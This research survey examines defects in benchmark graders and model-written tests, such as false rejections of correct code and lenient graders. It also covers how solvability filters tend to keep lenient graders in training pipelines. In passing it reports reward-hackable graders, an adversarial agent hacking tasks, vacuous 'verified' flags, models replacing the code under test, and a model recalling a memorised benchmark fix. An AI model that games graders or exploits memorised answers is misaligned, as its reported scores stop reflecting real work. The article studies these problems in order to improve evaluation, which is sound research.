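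A test can also cover more than the task describes. One change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three problems with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The SWE-bench task based on that change describes only one, but its tests check all three. OpenAI reports that models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

### One solution taken as the only one

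Other tests check details that a correct solution is free to choose. In a task from the code checker pylint, the developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name. That name doesn't appear in the task. A solution that does the same work in a function with another name fails at the import, before any test runs.

Graders for other kinds of work can be just as narrow. Zhang and colleagues found a grader in Agents' Last Exam, also of unstated authorship, that gives a 0 to standard syntax for SLURM, a program that schedules jobs on computing clusters. Model judges make similar mistakes. The judge in MCP-Atlas rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 of 500 tasks.

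*VerifierBench* (2026) traces 119 rejections of valid solutions to unjustified checks in 16 model-written graders. Some graders rejected answers written in ways the task permitted, or failed agents for using tools it allowed. Others had an incomplete list of valid categories, or prohibited edits to source files that the task allowed agents to change. The study chose these graders because they had failed, so its counts do not show how common each mistake is.

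To avoid rejecting correct solutions, one rule that Zhang and colleagues give to models writing graders is to use the weakest comparison that still separates correct solutions from wrong ones. Before writing a check, the model should consider whether a correct solution in a different form would pass it. The rule can also let wrong answers through, because it recommends checking whether the submission contains the right value, and a search for "12" also accepts "112".

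### How often human-written tests do this

OpenAI's 2024 screening of SWE-bench flagged 61.1% of tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. These figures probably overestimate serious defects, because the screening discarded a task if any one of three developers rated it 2 or higher on a severity scale from 0 to 3. OpenAI called the filter "likely to be overzealous".

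The screening that produced SWE-bench Verified still missed many bad tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks in the set that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The audit found serious defects in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

This figure concerns false rejections, though some later papers describe it as a figure for false passes. OpenAI wrote that these tasks have tests that "reject functionally correct submissions". Of the audited tasks, 35.5% had tests that enforced particular implementation details, 18.8% had tests for functions that the description did not mention, and 5.1% had other problems. The figure is a share of the audited tasks, not of submissions or of the whole 500-task benchmark, of which the 82 tasks are 16.4%. The rate among the 362 tasks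 outside the audit is probably much lower, since a test that rejects correct work is one reason a task stays unsolved.

Such tests can also favor a model that has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new setting called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled the setting from the release notes of the web framework Django.

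OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* extends the work to SWE-bench Pro and estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automated pipeline with a final human check identified 27.4%, and engineers identified 34.1%. Unlike the 59.4%, these figures include tasks with tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass. Weak tests were the main problem in 4.1% of tasks according to the pipeline and 9.4% according to the engineers. The other broken tasks, roughly a quarter of the benchmark, have strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions, which mostly penalize correct work. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

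Loosening the tests gives another estimate of how many correct solutions are rejected. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) has a language model relax tests that demand too much, checks the new versions automatically and regrades old patches with them. It reports that 61% of the flagged tasks' patches that had failed only the evaluation tests now passed. Some of these patches may be wrong, since a relaxed test can be too lenient.

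### Guessed answers

A model writing a grader may guess the right answer when it doesn't have it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' airline tasks, a customer wants the cheapest direct round trip to the West Coast and asks to use all her free baggage allowance. She is a silver member, and the airline's policy gives silver members one free bag on this type of ticket. The agent serving her has the policy, but the model writing the grader does not.

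Claude Code, running GLM-5.2, looked for the free baggage allowance in the airline's database. No existing reservation of this type included a bag, so it set the allowance to zero, and its grader rejected a correct booking with one free bag. It had treated past bookings as a record of what passengers were entitled to, but they show only what passengers had booked.

With Veritas's instructions and library of rules, Claude Code wrote a grader that required one bag. It had read in a note from another task that silver members get two free bags in ordinary economy, and it assumed one fewer for the cheaper ticket. This was a better guess, but giving the policy to the grader's author would be safer.

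Guessing also explains the false rejections in the protein task described earlier, where the feature to predict sits on cysteines. Qwen Code, running Qwen3.7-Plus, wrote a grader that computed its own answer from a rule fitted to the 11 training sequences. The rule marked no cysteines in sequences with two or fewer, and all of them in sequences with six or more. Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote a guessed answer into its grader. Both guesses were wrong, so both graders rejected the only correct submission. All the models had received the instruction "Do not invent a reference answer".

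### Tests that fail for mechanical reasons

Many model-written tests reject correct work because the tests themselves do not run properly. Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, examined 994 tests that models wrote to reproduce reported bugs. Such a test should fail on the faulty code and pass after the fix. Of the 435 that did not work, 258 had mechanical faults:

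| Fault | Tests |
|---|---|
| The test environment did not start correctly | 120 |
| The test used a library incorrectly | 101 |
| The test expected the output in another format | 26 |
| The tool delivered no test | 7 |
| The test referred to a missing file | 4 |

One test used a database table that it never created. Another compared two lists with the same names in a different order. Only 19 of the 435 failures came from misunderstanding what the bug report required. Some of the others were tests that never reproduced the bug, so not all 435 were false rejections.

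The models were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, both small and now old, and the failure rate depended heavily on the tool they used. With the general coding agent OpenHands, 91.8% of GPT-4o-mini's tests failed, compared with 39.2% of GPT-5-mini's. With AssertFlip, which has the model write a passing test and then reverses its assertion, the rates fell to 39.4% and 17.1%. Getting the test to run first probably removed many mechanical faults, although AssertFlip also produced fewer tests.

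### Tightening a grader can break it

The obvious way to fix a grader that accepts a wrong submission is to add a test that rejects it. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests for 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks whose existing tests appeared to accept wrong patches. Each new test targeted a particular patch.

A gate then added each new test to the project's own test file, applied the reference patch and ran the test. If the test failed, the system discarded it and asked the model for another. Of 111 tests, 40 passed, 65 failed, 3 crashed and 3 did not run. Among the 105 that passed or failed, 61.9% rejected the reference solution.

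Six such tests from a run without the gate were examined closely, and each had a definite bug. One asserted that Django's `escape` function turns HTML codes back into ordinary characters, when it does the opposite. Another passed the same argument to a function twice, which Python does not allow.

The 61.9% may overstate how often models make such mistakes. In three of the 11 tasks, the supposedly wrong patches were copies of the reference fix, which no sound test could reject. Because of a file mix-up, most tests in the gated run targeted patches other than the ones Rajan had confirmed. Sonnet 4 is also an old model.

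After the gate, a language model judged whether each test blocked its target by accepting the reference and rejecting the wrong patch. Rajan checked the judge by running the tests. In the run without the gate, 14 of the 19 approvals that could be checked were wrong, all because the test failed on the reference. The judge also reported that seven of the eight truly faulty tasks in that run were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. In three runs with the gate, 16 of 42 approvals were wrong, all because the test accepted the wrong patch as well as the reference.

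Running each new test on both patches makes the judge unnecessary. With both checks, Rajan's later work produced a valid test for 290 of 324 wrong patches in a public training dataset.

Extra information can also lead a model to write too many checks. Zhang and colleagues removed the general rules for writing graders from Veritas but kept its descriptions of the evidence and its library of domain rules. On τ²-bench, agreement with the official verdicts fell from 0.79 to 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. OpenCode without any of the additions scored 0.56. The model given the extra information without the general rules wrote more assertions, and they rejected more correct attempts.

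### Why one reference solution is not enough

The gate would not catch the pylint test that imports `get_annotation`, because the reference patch contains a function with that name. Catching it takes correct solutions that differ from the reference. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, collected them from coding agents for 619 tasks, with an average of 45 correct and 89 wrong patches per task. They then asked 12 combinations of model and coding agent to write tests and ran the tests on every patch. Four of the results:

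| Model | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

The last column gives the percentage of tasks where the tests failed on the original faulty code, passed with the reference patch, accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one. GPT-5.6-sol had the best result, 9.21%. Its tests failed on the faulty code and passed with the reference patch on 59.3% of tasks, so most of the test suites that passed those two checks still misjudged at least one other patch.

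The standard is demanding, since a single error among more than a hundred patches fails a task. Lu and colleagues also excluded the tasks that models found easy and counted crashes as errors. GPT-5.6-sol's tests accepted only half of the correct patches, which is the more informative figure.

One of these tests checks a setting that lists the addresses the Caddy web server should use. The test required an error if the list was empty, although neither the task nor the official tests did. It rejected about half of the correct patches. It also ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check but the task does not mention. Because the official tests determine which patches count as correct here, some of the "wrong" patches may be valid solutions that those tests are too strict to accept.

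Training can make models better at both accepting correct patches and rejecting wrong ones. Lu and colleagues trained a small model on examples of test writing, which they chose either by the reference patch alone or by performance on many patches. With the same amount of data, the second method raised the share of correct patches accepted from 44.0% to 50.3% and the share of wrong patches rejected from 59.0% to 64.4%.

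*CLI-Universe* (2026) reports a much better result from a less demanding check. Its pipeline for creating command-line tasks wrote new tests for 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, and the official solutions passed on 91% of the sampled tasks. The model that writes the tests receives a description of what they should establish and revises them against a list of quality criteria. Because the comparison uses only the official solution to each task, it shows that about 9% of the test suites were too strict, but not how many of the others would reject different correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues' graders, which also erred mainly by being too strict, accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on a newer version of the benchmark.

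### Why false rejections go unnoticed

A false rejection looks like an ordinary failure by the agent. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can revive old software, describes 28 defects in its graders, 24 of them false rejections. In all but one case, the researchers initially blamed the model.

A grader's author can miss the problem for a similar reason. In eight of the 16 graders that *VerifierBench* analyzes, the author's trial solutions all had the form that the faulty check accepted, so they passed. In the other eight, no solution that should have passed did so during the trials, which was a clear warning.

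*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* recommends solving each case exactly as the specification tells the agent to and recording the resulting error. If the error exceeds the grader's tolerance, no agent can be expected to pass. It also recommends investigating the task whenever several separately written solutions agree with each other but not with the expected answer. Agreement is weaker evidence if the same model wrote all the solutions, since it may have misread the task the same way each time.

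## Do models write different grading bugs than people do?

People also write graders with vacuous checks, careless comparisons and misplaced trust, so few of the defects described so far are unique to models. Models may still produce them in different proportions. Researchers have proposed that model-written graders err towards rejecting correct work, and that a model that writes both a solution and its grader tends to make the same mistake in both.

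### The Veritas experiment

The best direct evidence on strictness comes from the Veritas experiment, the source of several graders described above. Zhang and colleagues had coding agents write new graders for tasks that already had official ones, then compared the verdicts. Each agent received the task's instruction, its starting state and a description of the form the grader should take, but not the reference solution, the official tests or any submission. The agent's model may still have seen the public benchmarks in training.

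The main comparison used 58 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, 138 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, 33 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 39 scientific tasks from TB-Science. Official graders can be wrong, so the team tested them before using their verdicts as the standard. It kept a task only if the official grader accepted the reference solution and rejected at least some other submissions. When a verdict differed from the expected one, a person decided whether the grader or the submission was wrong. The team dropped any submission that the official grader had wrongly accepted, and calls the remaining tasks and submissions "certified".

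Most of the submissions were constructed, and only τ²-bench included work by a real agent. For SWE-bench Verified, the submissions were the reference patch, an empty patch and the reference patch with one line missing. For the two command-line benchmarks, they were the states left by running the reference script, running a shortened version of it and doing nothing, plus copies of the finished state with one damaged file.

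### Cohen's kappa

Counting how often two graders agree can mislead when most submissions are wrong. On Terminal-Bench, 122 of the 189 certified submissions should fail, so a grader that rejects everything would agree with the official verdict 65% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

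Suppose that two graders judge 100 submissions:

| | Official grader accepts | Official grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| New grader accepts | 20 | 10 |
| New grader rejects | 10 | 60 |

The two graders agree on 80 of 100 submissions, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Each grader accepts 30% of the submissions. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 9% (0.3 × 0.3) and both would reject 49% (0.7 × 0.7), so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a grader that rejects everything gets 0.

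Sometimes the agent delivers no grader, or one that does not run. The figures below count every missing verdict as a wrong one.

### The same model, very different graders

The first comparison used GLM-5.2 throughout and varied the agent program, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. Seven programs received only the basic instructions. Veritas is OpenCode, one of those seven, with extra guidance.

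| Benchmark | Weakest of the seven | Strongest of the seven | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.16 (Gemini CLI) | 0.73 (Claude Code) | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.40 (Gemini CLI) | 0.69 (pi) | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench | −0.04 (Terminus 2) | 0.39 (Codex CLI) | 0.47 |
| TB-Science | −0.20 (pi) | 0.47 (OpenCode) | 0.55 |

Veritas came first on all four, but by only 0.03 to 0.08. The team ran each configuration once, and when it repeated Claude Code on τ²-bench, the score moved by 0.08, so the order at the top is uncertain. Variation like that can't explain the much larger gap between the weakest and strongest programs.

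Missing graders account for much of the gap on Terminal-Bench. When graders from the program pi ran, they agreed with the official verdicts more closely than any other program's graders did (kappa 0.67). But they gave no verdict on 67 of the 189 submissions, which pulled pi's score down to 0.05. Veritas left only seven without a verdict. Counting a missing verdict as an error makes sense if every task must have a grader. But a pipeline that produces training tasks can discard any task that lacks one, which wastes money but doesn't teach the model anything wrong.

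The choice of model also affects the results, and any general claim about model-written graders has to account for that. With Qwen3.7-Plus instead of GLM-5.2, Veritas scored 0.68 on Terminal-Bench. With GPT-5.6-sol, it did worse than OpenAI's own Codex CLI on all three benchmarks that produced usable results. On the fourth, τ²-bench, GPT-5.6-sol delivered graders for none of the 47 banking tasks under Veritas and for two under Codex CLI.

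### What the extra guidance does

Veritas adds three things to OpenCode. The first is a list of the evidence the finished grader will receive, such as the database before and after the attempt. The list matters because the agent writing the grader can explore things the grader will never receive. The second is a searchable library of 19,603 domain rules, for requirements the task text leaves out. The third is a set of nine general rules that stand in for tests the agent cannot run. They include judging outcomes instead of implementation details and failing any submission that only claims success.

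Zhang and colleagues then removed one addition at a time:

| Version | τ²-bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| All three additions | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Without the evidence list | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Without the domain library | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Without the general rules | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Plain OpenCode | 0.56 | 0.68 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the evidence list mainly helped the agent produce a working grader. Removing it raised the number of submissions with no verdict from 15 to 46 but barely changed the accuracy of the remaining verdicts. Veritas does not use the library on this benchmark because the library is meant for judging conversations.

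On τ²-bench, the graders fell below plain OpenCode's without the library, as they did without the general rules. But some of the library's benefit probably comes from information about the benchmark that the other programs lacked. Its 77 airline rules come from other τ²-bench tasks, and its 698 banking entries are titles of τ²-bench's own policy documents.

The two command-line benchmarks are the fairer tests of Veritas because the team developed it on τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks and added the command-line benchmarks only after finalizing the design. Adding the same guidance to Claude Code raised its Terminal-Bench score from 0.24 to 0.59, largely because it delivered graders where it had previously failed to. Its scores on τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified fell slightly.

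### Are model-written graders stricter?

On Terminal-Bench, the Veritas graders accepted 15 of the 33 reference solutions, or 45%. They rejected 32 of the 33 null submissions and 89% of the wrong submissions made by cutting or damaging the reference. Seven verdicts were missing, but even if all seven were for reference solutions, the graders still rejected 11 correct ones. Zhang and colleagues also audited official graders, and most of the faults they found made the graders too lenient. They conclude that generated and official graders make opposite mistakes.

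The false rejections are real, but the contrast with official graders is much less certain. Official graders have usually accepted the reference solution before publication, and certification repeated that check. On Terminal-Bench, the reference solution failed its own tests in 22 of 66 tasks, and the team excluded all 22 as problems with its own setup. Most probably were, but an over-strict official grader would have been excluded too. The remaining official graders all accepted the reference solution, while the models had to write their graders without seeing one.

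Certification also removed ten wrong submissions that the official Terminal-Bench tests had accepted, so a generated grader that also accepted them lost no points.

The choice of submissions also biases the comparison. The correct ones on Terminal-Bench are the 33 reference solutions and 34 variants of them, 15 of which have the same effect as the reference. None is an independent solution that takes another approach, the kind that narrow official tests reject, so the official graders had few chances to be too strict. The wrong submissions come from doing nothing or from generic damage, such as emptying a file or multiplying its first number by 1.1. These are easier to catch than plausible wrong solutions, so the generated graders had few chances to be too lenient.

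OpenAI's reviewers flagged 61.1% of SWE-bench tasks, which suggests that human-written tests can be very strict when nobody has reviewed them for grading. Those tests are not a fair comparison either, since the people who wrote them did not write them as graders.

Two independent studies suggest that models often write wrong expected values. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) ran tests from three model-based tools on the code from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and found failed assertions in the tests from all three. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked models for 50 test cases per contest problem, each with an input and the right output. Few of the test cases were valid when checked against a correct solution. The models in both studies are old, but any author without a correct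 program to run still has to work out the answer. The strictness in the Veritas experiment may therefore owe more to the missing reference solution than to whether the author was a model or a person.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the direction of a grader's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. There is broad support for the claim about what it checks, since checkers of mathematical answers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, and software tests err mostly by accepting wrong programs. As evidence that the builder matters, they cite Rajan's repair tests, most of which rejected the reference solution. But Rajan had asked the model to make lenient graders stricter, so overly strict tests were to be expected. Nobody seems to have run a fair test, in which people and models would write graders from the same materials and the graders would be judged on the same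 independent solutions.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose the orders file contains canceled orders and the instruction does not mention them. A model that includes them in the reference solution will probably include them in the grader too. The solution and grader agree, so the task passes its tests, but the grader rejects any agent that sensibly leaves the canceled orders out. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the phrase "circularity of error" for a closely related practice, in which the expected answers for a program's tests come from the program itself.

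The CUA-Gym pipeline has one agent build the finished state and another write the grader. Wang and colleagues did this to avoid graders that check how the finished state was built. Such a grader might look for a particular formula that the setup script inserted, when the task only asks for the right total.

The two agents run as separate processes with separate folders, and the grader's author cannot read the other agent's scripts. It can read the instruction, its context and a guide to the application, and it can inspect both machines through a read-only interface. The grader must score the finished task exactly 1 and the untouched one exactly 0. After a failed round, the grader's author sends a written review to the other agent, which revises its scripts.

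The barrier hides the other agent's method, but the grader's author can still see the finished machine. If that agent included the canceled orders, the grader's author can copy the mistake from the totals there. Both agents also read the same guide, which contains templates for building the finished state and patterns for scoring it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier reduces the problem without eliminating it. They regard their smooth training curves as a sign that the design works, but measuring the barrier's contribution would require a comparison without it.

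Experiments on ordinary programming problems support hiding the solution while a model writes tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write solutions to short Python tasks and kept wrong ones that few of the official tests exposed. The models' own tests caught 25% of these faults when written before any code and about 14% when written after the faulty code. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help. Both rates are low partly because the study selected faults that were hard to detect.

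Seeing a solution can make a model write worse tests even when another model wrote the solution. In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) showed models a solution, warned them that it might be wrong and asked for tests. Every model they tried wrote worse tests than it did without the solution. GPT-4o had written nearly all the solutions, so the other models were mostly shown code they had not written. Having a different model write the grader would therefore not remove the need for a barrier between that model and the solution.

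Even with the code hidden, a model may misunderstand the task the same way twice. *Coding Triangle* (2025) compared the scores of models' solutions on official tests and on tests from the same model. When the model supplied only the inputs and a correct program supplied the outputs, the solutions scored up to 5% higher than on the official tests. When the model supplied both, they scored up to 40% higher. Repeated mistakes in the expected outputs would explain the larger gap, although the two methods also produced different inputs. The models' own tests still caught some of their errors.

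Ma and colleagues found that test suites built mainly by models missed more of the bugs in programs written by people than in programs written by models. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models simply tended to miss model-like errors. The models' errors were also much more alike than the people's. The researchers infer that model-written tests concentrate on the mistakes models typically make. Another possible explanation is that the human bugs, which came from programming contests, were harder to find. Either way, a model could be good at catching typical model errors and still repeat its own misreading of a particular task.

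Writing more tests helps less than it seems to, because tests from one source tend to miss the same bugs. Ma and colleagues approximate the chance that *n* tests catch a wrong solution as

1 − (1 − p)^m, where m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here p is the chance that a single test catches a wrong solution, ρ is the correlation between the tests' results, and m is the number of independent tests that would do equally well. If p is 0.2 and ρ is 0.1, then 50 tests do as well as about 8.5 independent ones and catch about 85% of wrong solutions. However many tests the model adds, m stays below 10 and the tests catch at most about 89%.

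Model judges' errors overlap in the same way. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the combined verdicts of nine leading models were equivalent to only about two independent votes. This matters for CUA-Gym, which relies on a panel of models from different families to catch what the two agents miss.

Human submissions can help a model write tests that catch more errors. Ma and colleagues gave a model correct human solutions and failed human submissions for 270 contest problems and had it look for inputs that separate the two. With 50 tests per problem, the resulting suites caught 90.6% of wrong submissions, compared with 81.1% for random inputs. But they caught every known wrong submission on only 32.6% of the problems, up from 16.7%. This method doesn't carry over to newly invented agent tasks, which have no archive of human attempts.

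### Bugs that seem peculiar to models

The clearest candidate is a check that exists only in name. The rules of Wang and colleagues forbid graders from setting a "verified" flag to true without computing anything, and from giving points after a comment that merely assumes success. An invented example combines the two:

```python
# assume the monthly totals are correct
totals_verified = True
if totals_verified:
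    score += 0.5
```

The fix is to replace the assignment with the comparison that the name implies, or to remove the points. Models may use such flags when a property is hard to check in code. One of the forbidden examples is called `chart_verified`, and checking a chart is harder than checking a cell. The rules suggest that the team had met the problem or expected to, but a list of forbidden patterns doesn't measure how often the problem occurs. People also leave placeholders in unfinished code, so the bug may not be peculiar to models.

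Another candidate is a test that replaces the code it should check. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) reports that when a test did not compile or run, models sometimes added new classes that override existing functionality instead of fixing the test. A grader repaired this way could check the model's replacement instead of the submission. Programmers also use stand-ins in tests, but usually for code they are not testing.

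A cruder failure is solving the problem instead of writing tests for it. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) found that models often did this when asked for test cases. DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, did it in 74% of outputs in one setting and 60% in another. A pipeline can detect this easily, because the output contains no tests to run. A subtler version appears in the log of a Veritas run on the protein task. Qwen3.7-Plus planned to "solve the problem myself first" and use its own answer as the correct one, but it could not settle on an answer and dropped the plan. If it had settled on a wrong answer, the grader would have looked complete but rejected the only correct submission.

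## Do solvability filters favour lenient graders?

Most pipelines have a solvability filter, which keeps a task only if some solver, usually a strong model, passes its grader. A grader that rejects every correct solution therefore rarely reaches training. But the filter also counts a pass when the grader accepts an incorrect solution, so it tends to keep lenient graders and discard over-strict ones.

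### Why pipelines filter

A task that no attempt passes gives the model nothing to learn from, and it may be impossible or have a broken grader. *Endless Terminals* (2026), which generates command-line tasks, discards about half of its candidates because OpenAI's o3 fails all 16 attempts at them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar step, followed by another that removes every task an adversarial agent hacked.

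Many pipelines also drop tasks that are too easy. *ProgAgent* (2026) has DeepSeek V4 Pro attempt each task eight times at each of four scales, and keeps it only if the pass rate is above zero and below 80% at every scale. This removed 35 of 250 candidates. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes repeating the filter between training stages with the current model, so that the easiest tasks drop out as the model improves.

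All of these filters use the pass rate to measure difficulty, but the pass rate also depends on the grader. In *Endless Terminals*, o3 passed about half of the tasks on all 16 attempts, which could mean that those tasks are easy, that their graders are lenient, or both.

### How the bias arises

Suppose that 10% of the graders in a pool accept everything, 10% reject everything and 80% are sound. (These shares are invented.) The solver truly succeeds on 10% of its attempts, and the pipeline keeps a task if at least one of four attempts passes. With a sound grader, the chance of that is

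1 − (1 − 0.1)⁴ ≈ 0.34

| Grader | Share of the pool | Tasks kept | Share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 10% | 100% | 27% |
| Rejects everything | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Sound | 80% | 34% | 73% |

The filter removes every grader that rejects everything, but it also discards two thirds of the sound ones. This raises the share of graders that accept everything from 10% of the pool to about 27%.

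Harder tasks make this worse. If the solver succeeds on 1% of attempts instead of 10%, graders that accept everything make up 76% of the graders left after filtering. More attempts help, because a sound grader is then more likely to record at least one pass. With 16 attempts and a 10% success rate, the share of accept-everything graders is 13%.

A filter that keeps a fraction q of its tasks can multiply the share of any defect by at most 1/q. *Endless Terminals* keeps about half of its candidates, so its filter could at most double the share of lenient graders. The *ProgAgent* filter keeps 86%, so it could raise the share by at most about a sixth.

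Dropping tasks that pass on all four attempts eliminates the graders that accept everything. It does not eliminate graders that are only partly lenient. If a grader's false-pass rate is f, its false-rejection rate is r and the solver's true success rate is s, an attempt passes with probability

p = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)f

and the chance that four attempts include at least one pass and at least one failure is

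1 − (1 − p)⁴ − p⁴

This chance is highest when p is one half. On a task that the solver rarely solves, false passes move p towards one half, so they make the task more likely to survive. On an easy task, false rejections have the same effect:

| Solver's true success rate | Sound grader | Accepts half of wrong answers | Rejects half of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 87% | 19% |
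| 50% | 88% | 68% | 68% |
| 90% | 34% | 19% | 87% |

Each percentage is the chance that the filter keeps the task. In the top row, the filter keeps the task about 2.5 times as often with the lenient grader as with the sound one. The lenient grader also gives a poor training signal, since 82% of the submissions it accepts are wrong. The top row matters most because pipelines usually want tasks that are hard for the model.

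### Proving solvability without a solver

One way to avoid the bias is to test the grader on the reference solution instead of on a solver's attempts. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly extends a task's reference solution, adjusts the grader and instruction to match, and requires the solution to pass in a fresh workspace. The method can therefore keep tasks that solvers almost never pass. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 90% of a sample of first-round tasks within four attempts but only 2.5% of a sample from round 15. A filter based on those attempts would have discarded nearly all of round 15, and even a few tasks with lenient graders could have made up much of what was left.

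In the example pool, this check would raise the share of graders that accept everything only from 10% to 11%, because it keeps every sound grader. Also requiring graders to reject the untouched starting state would remove all those that accept everything. *CLI-Universe* applies both requirements. Together they remove graders that always give the same verdict, but they keep a grader that checks only the output's format, since it rejects the starting state, where the file is missing, and accepts the file written by the reference solution. They would also discard legitimate tasks in which the right action is to change nothing, such as the impossible requests in τ-bench.

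*T1* (2026) used the same recursive method and then had a language model audit the results. Of 15,000 tasks that had already been through executable validation, the model accepted 5,902, rejected 5,847 and rated the rest borderline. It rejected tasks for hidden requirements and leaked tests as well as weak graders, so the number of rejections does not show how many graders were lenient.

The bias can also return after the tasks are built. Li and colleagues fine-tune models on successful attempts. If a solver truly succeeds 10% of the time, a grader that accepts half of wrong answers adds 5.5 times as many attempts to the training data as a sound grader. GRPO has a similar effect because it learns only from groups with mixed scores. With groups of four, the chance of a mixed group equals the chance of passing the two-sided filter above.

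### CUA-Gym's conditions and its second score

The CUA-Gym pipeline of Wang and colleagues accepts a task from its two writing agents only if the scripts that create the starting and finished states both run without an error, the grader gives the finished state a score of 1 and the starting state a score of 0, and the grader's code contains none of the forbidden patterns.

The two score conditions remove graders that accept or reject everything, and the forbidden patterns cover some vacuous checks. But the conditions test the grader on only two states. A grader that gives full marks for any edit to the right cell could satisfy all five.

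The later filter can catch some of these graders. After a panel of language models has voted on each task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts it several times. Each attempt gets a score from the grader and another from a visual model, which looks at the final screenshot and a checklist. The pipeline then compares the two averages:

| Average scores | What happens to the task |
|---|---|
| Both between 0 and 1, and close together | The pipeline accepts it |
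| Both 0 | The pipeline removes it as probably unsolvable |
| Both 1 on the first trial | The pipeline keeps only a sample of such tasks |
| Far apart | The grader's author revises the grader |

Comparing the grader's average score with the visual model's helps catch lenient graders. If a grader accepts half of the wrong answers on a task that the solver rarely solves, its average will be well above the visual model's, so the pipeline sends it back. The comparison can also rescue tasks whose graders are too strict. An ordinary solvability filter would discard a task whose grader rejected every attempt, but this pipeline asks for a repair if the visual model scored some of those attempts as successful.

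The comparison is imperfect because a screenshot may not show whether a cell contains a formula or a typed number. Averages can also match by accident, for instance if the grader accepts only a wrong attempt and the visual model accepts only a right one. And the grader gives partial credit while the visual model outputs only yes or no, so the two can differ even when neither is wrong.

The vote removed about 3,100 tasks and the attempts another 1,278, leaving the 32,112 in the dataset. The attempts removed less than 4% of the tasks that reached them, so by the limit given earlier they could have raised the share of lenient graders by at most about 4% of its previous value. The solvability filter's bias is probably not a serious problem in CUA-Gym. Its lenient graders more likely come from what the filter misses, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some overly loose checks may remain.

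### Attempts with and without a hint

*CLI-Universe* keeps a task only if an attempt without a hint fails and an attempt with a hint succeeds. The hint gives the main steps of a solution and some expected intermediate states. This filter and the pipeline's other checks leave 33.6% of the original candidates.

A lenient grader is more likely to pass both attempts, but the filter requires the attempt with the hint to pass and the one without it to fail. Suppose the solver truly succeeds 10% of the time without the hint and 60% with it. A sound grader gets through the filter 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6), while one that accepts half of wrong answers gets through only 36% of the time (0.45 × 0.8). If the false-pass rate is the same with and without the hint, lenient graders are less likely to get through than sound ones whenever the hinted attempt truly succeeds at least half the time. With weaker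 hints, the filter can favour lenient graders. If the solver truly succeeds only 20% of the time with the hint, the sound grader gets through 18% of the time and the lenient one 27%.

The filter has a different weakness with over-strict graders. Suppose the hint for the monthly-totals task includes the required month format, "2025-01", but the instruction does not. An agent without the hint writes "January" and fails, while an agent with the hint passes. The filter then keeps the task, even though its difficulty came from a requirement that the first agent could not have known. *CLI-Universe* reviews its task descriptions for clarity beforehand, which may catch some of these cases.

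### Harder versions of the same task

*RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that penalizes graders for being too lenient or too strict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes puzzle generators with graders. One generator, for example, creates grids of numbers and asks for the path across with the lowest total. Each generator has five difficulty levels. The same model attempts the puzzles, and the pipeline keeps a generator only if the solve rate falls significantly as difficulty rises (a one-sided test at the 5% level). The pipeline started with about 100 keywords and eight generators for each, and 418 generators passed both this test and the earlier reviews.

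Graders that accept or reject everything produce a flat line and fail. For the others, the pass rate formula can be rewritten as

pass rate = f + J × s, where J = 1 − f − r

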